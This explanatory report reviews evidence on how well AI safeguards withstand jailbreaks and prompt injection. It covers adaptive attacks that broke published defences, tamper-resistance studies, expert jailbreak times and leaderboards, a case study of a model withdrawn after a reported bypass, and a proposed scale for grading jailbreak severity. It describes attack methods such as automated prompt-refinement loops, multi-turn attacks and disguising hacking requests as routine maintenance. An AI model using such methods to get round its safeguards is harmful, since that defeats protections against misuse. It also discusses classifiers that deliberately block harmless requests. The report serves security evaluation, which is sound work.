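A developer that can't prove its system is secure has to rely on attacks, and it should start with a claim that attackers could refute. It might claim that skilled people who know the design would need at least 2,000 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for biology. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 hours of testing without a success.

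The testers would have to attack the same version that customers will use, with all its safeguards running, and adjust their methods as they learn. Planting weaknesses for them to find would give some idea of what they were likely to miss. The company should promise before the test to publish the result, whatever it is, including the cost and breadth of any break. If the company repairs a flaw the testers find, the 6,000 hours start again, because the earlier attacks failed against a different system.

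A second team with different skills would be especially valuable. In the bookshop example, one strong test reduced the chance of a serious flaw from 90% to 47%. A second test that was as strong as the first and independent of it would reduce that to about 8%. This figure would apply only until the developer changed the model or somebody invented a new kind of attack.

For a team of ten, 6,000 hours is about 15 weeks of full-time work. Some outside testers have had only a few days.

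## What happened when apparently secure defences were attacked harder

A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the attack was strong. In the most informative experiments, researchers therefore took a defence that had passed its designers' tests and attacked it again with more skill or effort. They did this first with image classifiers, then with language models, and more recently with commercial models.

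### Image classifiers that hid their gradients

To make a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker usually runs a program that uses the gradient to determine which way to nudge each pixel. The program then recalculates the gradient for the altered picture and repeats the process. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 repetitions.

They found that many defences stopped this kind of attack only by spoiling the gradient, an effect they called obfuscated gradients. A defence might include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding off the colours. It might alter each picture at random, so that a gradient calculated on one run is wrong on the next, or it might put the picture through so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker's program then fails to find pictures that would fool the classifier, even though they still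 exist.

The researchers examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the classifier, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which the researchers worked around by approximating the missing gradient, averaging over the random changes or rewriting the calculation. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's own limits on altering pictures.

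Four of the broken defences protected classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. Under attack, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. With two defences for larger photographs, accuracy fell to zero. The seventh defence kept accuracy at 55% on handwritten digits, but only because imperfections in the defence hindered the attack, and the principle behind it gave no protection. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers had proposed combining their defence with another method.

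The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on pictures altered to fool it. In the stronger version, a program creates new attacks at every stage of training, and the classifier learns from the worst attack the program can find. Formally, the designers look for the parameters *θ* that minimise the average, over all pictures *x*, of max_*δ* *L*(*x* + *δ*, *θ*), where *L* measures the classifier's error and *δ* is any alteration within the limit. This version kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not refute its designers' claims.

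Defenders could have spotted some of the failures themselves. An attacker who can see inside a classifier should do at least as well as one who can't, so if the attacker who can't does better, the gradient is probably misleading. It is also probably misleading if random guessing finds pictures that fool the classifier when the gradient attack finds none.

Many researchers took the advice and began to design attacks for their own defences, but these adaptive attacks could still be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how its authors broke all 13 of the defences they chose from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them adaptively. The 13 were chosen as instructive examples, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field.

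### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues thought that researchers had forgotten these lessons when they moved from image models to language models. Most were testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or running standard attack programs with little computing power. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr's team attacked 12 defences, adjusting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

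A few of the defences were meant mainly to stop jailbreaks, but most were meant to stop prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI system reading it acts against its user, perhaps by sending private data to a stranger.

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, tried them on the target, scored the results and used the scores to propose better prompts. The researchers had several versions of this program and chose the one they expected to work best against each defence. They then checked the successes by hand, because a program that learns from an automatic judge can learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the defence.

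| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
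| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting marks the text that a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks on these two defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time in static tests, but an adaptive attacker could succeed more than 95% of the time. Both defences seemed to add almost nothing, since the same types of attack worked whether or not they were in place. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

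Training on known attacks failed, as it had with image classifiers, because attackers could use a different attack. According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the training itself includes new attacks, as in the method that survived in 2018. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

The detectors had trouble because many successful attacks looked like routine office messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless messages, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

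The contest for human attackers confirmed the results. People found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 69 on MELON and 123 on the detectors in their strictest setting. These are counts, not rates, so they do not show which defence was hardest to break.

### How far the twelve results reach

Nasr and colleagues set no meaningful limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way a good cipher is if a cluster of ordinary chips can overcome it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but a developer choosing safeguards also needs to know the resources an attack requires, which they leave to later research.

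The results also don't show which defences are better. The researchers mostly kept the tests from each original paper, so PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98% come from different tasks. PIGuard's lower figure may reflect a better defence or just an easier test.

The biggest limitation of these results as evidence about misuse is probably the choice of defences. Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly defences against jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection. The two problems are related, but a system that reads email has to act on some of what it reads, so a planted instruction can look like legitimate work, whereas a request for help with a chemical weapon has few innocent versions.

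Most of the 12 defences were also research proposals, tested one at a time. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the study did not test the combined safeguards that these companies put around their most capable models. It did include one commercial product, Google's Model Armor, which did no better than the academic detectors. The study is very good evidence that a low attack success rate on a static test means little, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to jailbreak a leading company's model.

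### Safeguards built into open weights

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards for open-weight models that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) simulated retraining attacks during training and adjusted the model so that they would fail. It reported that the safeguards could survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *Representation Noising* (Rosati et al., 2024) instead tried to scramble the information inside a model that an attacker would need to recover harmful abilities.

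If these methods worked, they would weaken the main objection to open weights. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found them much less durable than they had appeared. In some cases, shuffling the training examples or using a standard training program instead of the one the designers had used was enough to defeat the safeguards.

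As with obfuscated gradients, the original attacks had failed for incidental reasons. Someone who wants to retrain a model will try several settings and needs only one to work. Qi and colleagues asked researchers to make narrower claims, tied to a precise threat model, because even experts found these defences very hard to evaluate. They did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models this way in *Deep Ignorance*. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search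 tool. They were also small, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. AISI described this kind of evidence as early.

Open models that people actually use have done badly. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, between 98% and 100% of the time in every field tested. A published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the hundreds of harmful requests it needed to test other companies' models.

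### Expert hours against deployed models

Companies that host their own models can add more layers of protection and repair those layers after each break. The best evidence that this helps is the UK institute's records of how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak.

| Target | Type of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biology | 10 minutes, using a known jailbreak |
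| Another leading model, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| One model, tested in two areas | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |

The table combines figures from AISI, a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks* and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Each time in the table comes from a few experts testing a particular system, so an hour's difference between two rows means little. A difference between minutes and hours is less likely to be due to chance.

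The same model's safeguards could take about 30 times as long to break in biology as in other areas. Companies had built extra classifiers that covered only biological requests. AISI thinks subjects with few innocent uses may also be easier to defend. If so, misuse for hacking will remain difficult to prevent, because a security engineer checking a company's software and a criminal looking for a way in often ask the same questions.

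More capable models were not reliably safer. Across models in a public contest, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Greater capability can also help an attacker, who might use a language or code that the main model understands but the weaker model monitoring it does not. According to AISI, the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company put into developing and testing them.

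The institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify the final version.

The next model was no harder to break in this respect. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, as summarised by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch. Its experts developed some within hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI fixed the attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

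### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

The institute's early reports did not name the models it compared, but FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 does.

Timm and colleagues built their 1,000 random attacks, and the 500 chosen by a red-teamer, from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They aimed these attacks at 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and hacking threats. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on at least 54 of the requests in one field.

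Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million conversations across the four models. The testers therefore first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than half. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 different requests, and finally on the full set. This shortcut probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since one that worked exactly 75% of the time would have about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

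| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the red-teamer | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For hacking alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that someone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary search engine. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had already exposed, and did not tailor the attacks to any one model. Someone who did would probably find even more weaknesses.

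The good results for Claude and GPT appear to hold across releases. About two weeks earlier, FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The testers screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting than the other models, a disadvantage because lower settings generally make a model easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, using public methods that other companies could copy.

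According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, Gleave has worked on robustness for a decade and until recently was fairly pessimistic about defending models against people who want to cause great harm. But he also said that the leaderboard, which leaves out adaptive attacks, is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

The results for GPT-5.5 show how much that omission matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any field with 1,500 fixed attacks, but the UK institute's experts found one for hacking in six hours. The two teams may have tested different versions of the safeguards, because OpenAI changed them after the institute's test. Even so, the institute's record with GPT-5.6 suggests that a determined expert would have had a reasonable chance of breaking the later versions too.

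### Persistent attackers and newer models

Attackers can benefit from persistence without much expertise. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks that continued over a conversation. The conversational attacks raised the success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. The rate rose by more than 54 percentage points against both Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

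Longer conversations did not always help the attacker, since three Amazon models resisted them better than single messages. Turning on the reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success of longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. A customer who saw only the model's name would not know which level of protection they had.

Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used a tool in which one AI model attacks another and revises its attempts. An early version of the study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, reports that the strongest method succeeded on 11.5% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of those to Fable 5. All the methods together produced 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. The attacking model usually needed only one or two revisions, with no human expert involved.

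This does not contradict FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. A 6.1% success rate is far below the 75% that FAR.AI required, so a model can have many narrow weaknesses and no known universal one. How much the 702 answers matter depends on what they contained. A criminal who needs one particular answer may need only a narrow jailbreak, but someone who needs help throughout a long project would have to find a new one each time they got stuck.

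Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests these with attacks drawn from public contests. In November it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google model. The OpenAI model is clearly harder to break, but an attacker could make 50 attempts in an afternoon unless the company noticed and closed the account.

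On 1 December the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced another index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. It also measures whether they still answer harmless ones, because a company could otherwise do well on robustness by refusing nearly everything. But companies can prepare for common techniques, so a public ranking based on them has the same weakness as the static tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised.

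### Breakable, but at a higher price

Pessimists can point to many failures. Athalye and colleagues at least partly broke seven of nine defences, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 of 13, and Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 of 12. The UK institute reported a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Researchers tend to choose defences they expect to break, but the designers' own tests had convinced them that these defences worked. Even if a defence has stopped every attack so far, a stronger attacker will probably do better.

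Optimists mostly claim that better defences make attacks slower and more expensive, and the evidence also supports them. In biology, the time the UK institute's experts needed to break the defences rose from minutes to hours. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of a random search differed by a factor of more than 200 between the weakest and strongest models.

Timm and colleagues recommend adding layers of safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, while Nasr and colleagues found that extra detectors did not solve the underlying problem. Both can be right, because each layer can make an attack take longer and require more effort without making it impossible. The delay helps a company that hosts its model more than a researcher who publishes a fixed defence, because the company can watch for repeated attempts and fix the weaknesses they reveal.

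Even the stronger safeguards are not very expensive for an expert to break. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,800, far less than the $14,000 that FAR.AI estimated as the minimum for a random search of two similar models. The public is protected because few people have the necessary skill and fewer still want to cause mass harm, but automated attacks could make the skill less scarce. The evidence supports saying that the best safeguards now stop casual attackers and slow down experts, but it doesn't support relying on them alone when one successful attack could be catastrophic.

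### Which results depended on public access

Few of these discoveries required releasing a dangerous model to the public. Athalye and colleagues needed full access only to image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues could study most of their 12 defences on models that were already available. Experiments on tamper resistance do need the weights, because they test what happens when someone changes them, but researchers can use small models or work under an agreement with the developer.

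The UK institute broke through GPT-5.6's defences before its launch, so OpenAI was able to fix the reported flaws before customers or criminals had the model. This is the clearest case of selected testers finding serious flaws without a public release.

FAR.AI's comparison benefited from public access. Its testers used the paid APIs that the four companies offer to software developers, so they needed neither the weights nor special permission to look inside the models. Each company could have given FAR.AI the same access before release, but those with the weakest safeguards would have had the most reason to refuse. A leaderboard that included only willing companies might have left out Grok and Gemini.

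## Claude Fable 5: release, withdrawal and return, June to July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after its own staff and outside experts had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Three days later it withdrew the model for everyone because the US government had imposed export controls after learning of one reported jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July, but the people involved still disagreed about whether the jailbreak had been dangerous.

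### Testing before the release

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on the same day for the organisations that already had Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

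When Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older, weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so its staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

Before launch, people in an external bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute.

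These results leave more room for doubt than the totals suggest. The partner's test was static. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is consistent with a true average as low as about 330 hours per universal jailbreak, even if attackers never improved. The UK institute also got further than the bounty hunters. Anthropic acknowledged on launch day that the institute had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's safety documentation as saying that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak. At the end of June it still said that nobody had found one, which does not rule out that a tester had come close.

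Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they did much. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

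### The safety margin

A request to find security flaws in a program could come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone planning to break in. Anthropic therefore sorts cybersecurity requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It published the categories after the model's return. In them, "dual use" means useful for both attack and defence.

| Category | Example | What the classifier should do |
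|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing a working exploit, or finding flaws that other available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a simple or known flaw | Allow, though it blocks some by mistake |

A classifier can't place every request correctly. If Anthropic set it to block only the first two categories, a small error or some clever wording would let a dangerous request through. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material in this margin. In the bookshop, the margin is the rule against discussing plot twists. A customer who persuades the chatbot to reveal a twist in chapter three has got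 past the classifier but still doesn't know how the novel ends.

The margin helps against jailbreaks that shift the classifier's judgement a little. It gives much less protection against a universal jailbreak.

It also interrupts a lot of honest work. If one session in every 1,000 involves a real attempt at misuse and the classifiers interrupt 50, at least 49 of those interruptions affect harmless users. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and on launch day security workers were joking about the ordinary tasks the model refused.

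### From a report to a shutdown

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 would identify flaws in software if they presented the task as routine maintenance. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

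Accounts of 12 June contradict each other. An administration official said officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and described the problem only as a national security threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval, including people living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Nolan (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use (*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos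 model*).

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the researchers had found a narrow jailbreak of no practical value to an attacker. On the day of the order, it said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It tested this further over the next two weeks and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

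The administration considered the jailbreak serious but objected more to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible" partner of both the company and the government had found the jailbreak. Nolan reports Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

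Two further reports could lend weight to the government's fears, but they reveal little about the bypass itself. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were uneasy about how many organisations Anthropic had added to Project Glasswing, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of ties to China. The NSA may have had good reasons, but it took this position before the launch, so it can't have been assessing the bypass, which Amazon found afterwards. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. That would be important if true, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

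Anthropic had meanwhile shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She thought the researchers had simply asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that turning the answers into test scripts had taken several manual steps. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

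By 16 June more than 125 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Fortune (2026), they included Bruce Schneier, former Facebook head of security Alex Stamos and former NSA AI officer Vinh Nguyen. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises their case that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several others can do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. The signatories know the field, so their letter is good evidence of what other models can do. But if Moussouris was right, almost none of them had read the report, which makes the letter weak evidence of what Amazon found.

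The comparison with weaker models is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour, but it covers only easy flaws. Moussouris wrote that the researchers used flaws that were already public and others they had planted. If Haiku 4.5 can demonstrate such a flaw, an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into doing so. The comparison does not show how much the technique would have unlocked on difficult code, where a Mythos-class model ought to outperform the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but its published account does not describe a trial on harder software. Such a trial would have answered the government's most reasonable worry.

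Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code. Exploit development is on the company's list of high-risk requests that Fable 5 should block, so in that one case the researchers arguably got beyond the safety margin. The importance of this depends on whether one judges a jailbreak by the type of task it unblocks or by what the attacker gains. On the public evidence, the gain was close to zero and the order looks disproportionate, but the government may have had evidence it did not publish.

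Other people claimed to have broken Fable 5 in the same week. One well-known AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that it was not a real one. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, wrote for the security company 0DIN that 11 jailbreaks it already knew of worked on Fable 5 on the first day. 0DIN had counted 130 for Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. Its business benefits from attention to jailbreaks, but its figures support both sides, since far fewer known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 but some still did. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, also concluded that users had got past the restrictions almost at once. He had nevertheless signed the letter against the export controls, which is consistent with thinking that a safeguard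 failed but that the failure did not justify a shutdown.

### The repair and its cost

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments.

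By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the new classifier.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It did not say how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it could not be fixed, at least for the wording Amazon used, but right that the attempt would have a downside. After the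 model's return, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

The repair may have done little to hinder attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. For flaws that easy to find, the repair mainly changed which model gave the answer. It would matter more for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

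Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, another safeguard that it had deliberately made too broad. At launch, the classifier blocked almost every biology question, including ordinary ones about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it.

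The new, narrower classifier, which Anthropic announced on 7 August, cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. The model still would not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work. The announcement gives no comparable figure for how well the new classifier withstands jailbreaks. This was a kind of staged release by subject, possible only because Anthropic runs the model itself.

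### Tests since the return

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. Later independent tests had mixed results. FAR.AI used fixed attacks in July and found no universal jailbreak, while Franco's automated attacker, which revised its attempts, obtained hundreds of harmful answers. A later version of Franco's study also covers Fable 5.1. Neither study covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, so customers need new tests to know how secure the current version is.

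### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The government and Anthropic had argued about whether a jailbreak was serious without an agreed way to measure severity. After the model's return, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, drafted with feedback from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

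Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Fable 5 returned, and they overlap a good deal with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's name | CNAS's name |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains, compared with what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks or targets the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
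| How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack | Ease of weaponisation | No equivalent |
| How easily attackers can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task | No equivalent | Depth |

Under Anthropic's rules, reviewers may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is immediately rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

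Under this rule, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021 but would rate zero now, because every security scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's output is the same. A severity score can therefore become too high as other tools improve, and reviewers have to compare each new jailbreak with the tools available at the time.

The rule is sensible for a single jailbreak but can mislead when many companies use it, because the baseline includes other AI models. If two companies release equally capable models and someone jailbreaks both, neither jailbreak gives an attacker anything that the other doesn't. Each company could then score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers can now do something they couldn't do the year before. To avoid this, reviewers could compare a jailbreak with tools that attackers can use without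 breaking any safeguard. The draft refers to widely available tools, which could be read to include or exclude jailbroken models.

Anthropic wrote the scale just after defending itself by arguing that weaker models could match what Amazon found. The scale makes that defence decisive, since the June bypass would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right. This doesn't show that Anthropic designed the rule to excuse itself. Marginal risk was a familiar idea long before June, and CNAS, which sells no models, also wanted to give a low rating to jailbreaks that unlock only what people can already get. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and asked for criticism.

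The bigger difficulty is that the choice of comparison models and test tasks can decide the score. In June, a test using easy flaws would have produced a gain of zero, while one using harder flaws might not have. A developer grading its own product has a reason to prefer the easy ones. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process in which officials reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Their assessment would be more credible than a developer's score, provided that they publish enough for outsiders to check it.

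### What release revealed

At first sight, Fable 5 seems to support the case for release. Anthropic was confident in its safeguards after thousands of hours of private testing, but a bypass found within two days of general access led it to retrain a classifier.

But the private testers were mostly looking for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said it expected people to find narrow ones. Testers may well have found something like Amazon's technique and thought it too minor to report. The release mainly revealed a disagreement over how much a minor jailbreak matters. Private testing could not have settled that disagreement, because the government had not said beforehand what it would accept.

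The bypass could also have been found without a public release. Amazon had been a launch partner in Project Glasswing since April, so Anthropic could have asked Amazon's researchers to attack Fable 5 before 9 June, under an arrangement like the one it had with the UK institute. A larger group of selected testers would probably have found the bypass with less disruption for everyone, although Anthropic could not have known in advance that Amazon's team would be the one to find it.

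General release was much better at exposing false alarms. Testers hired to break a model spend their time on harmful requests, so they see few of the harmless ones that a classifier wrongly blocks. Ordinary programmers, doctors and students ran into those when they began using Claude Fable 5.

### A standard of no jailbreaks

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted during the talks that Anthropic give Fable 5 guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had already argued in its statement of 12 June that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

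Earlier testing supports Anthropic on this point. The UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and narrow ones are easier to find. The number of users makes the standard even harder to meet. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If only one in a million of 200 million users found a narrow jailbreak, 200 users would have found one.

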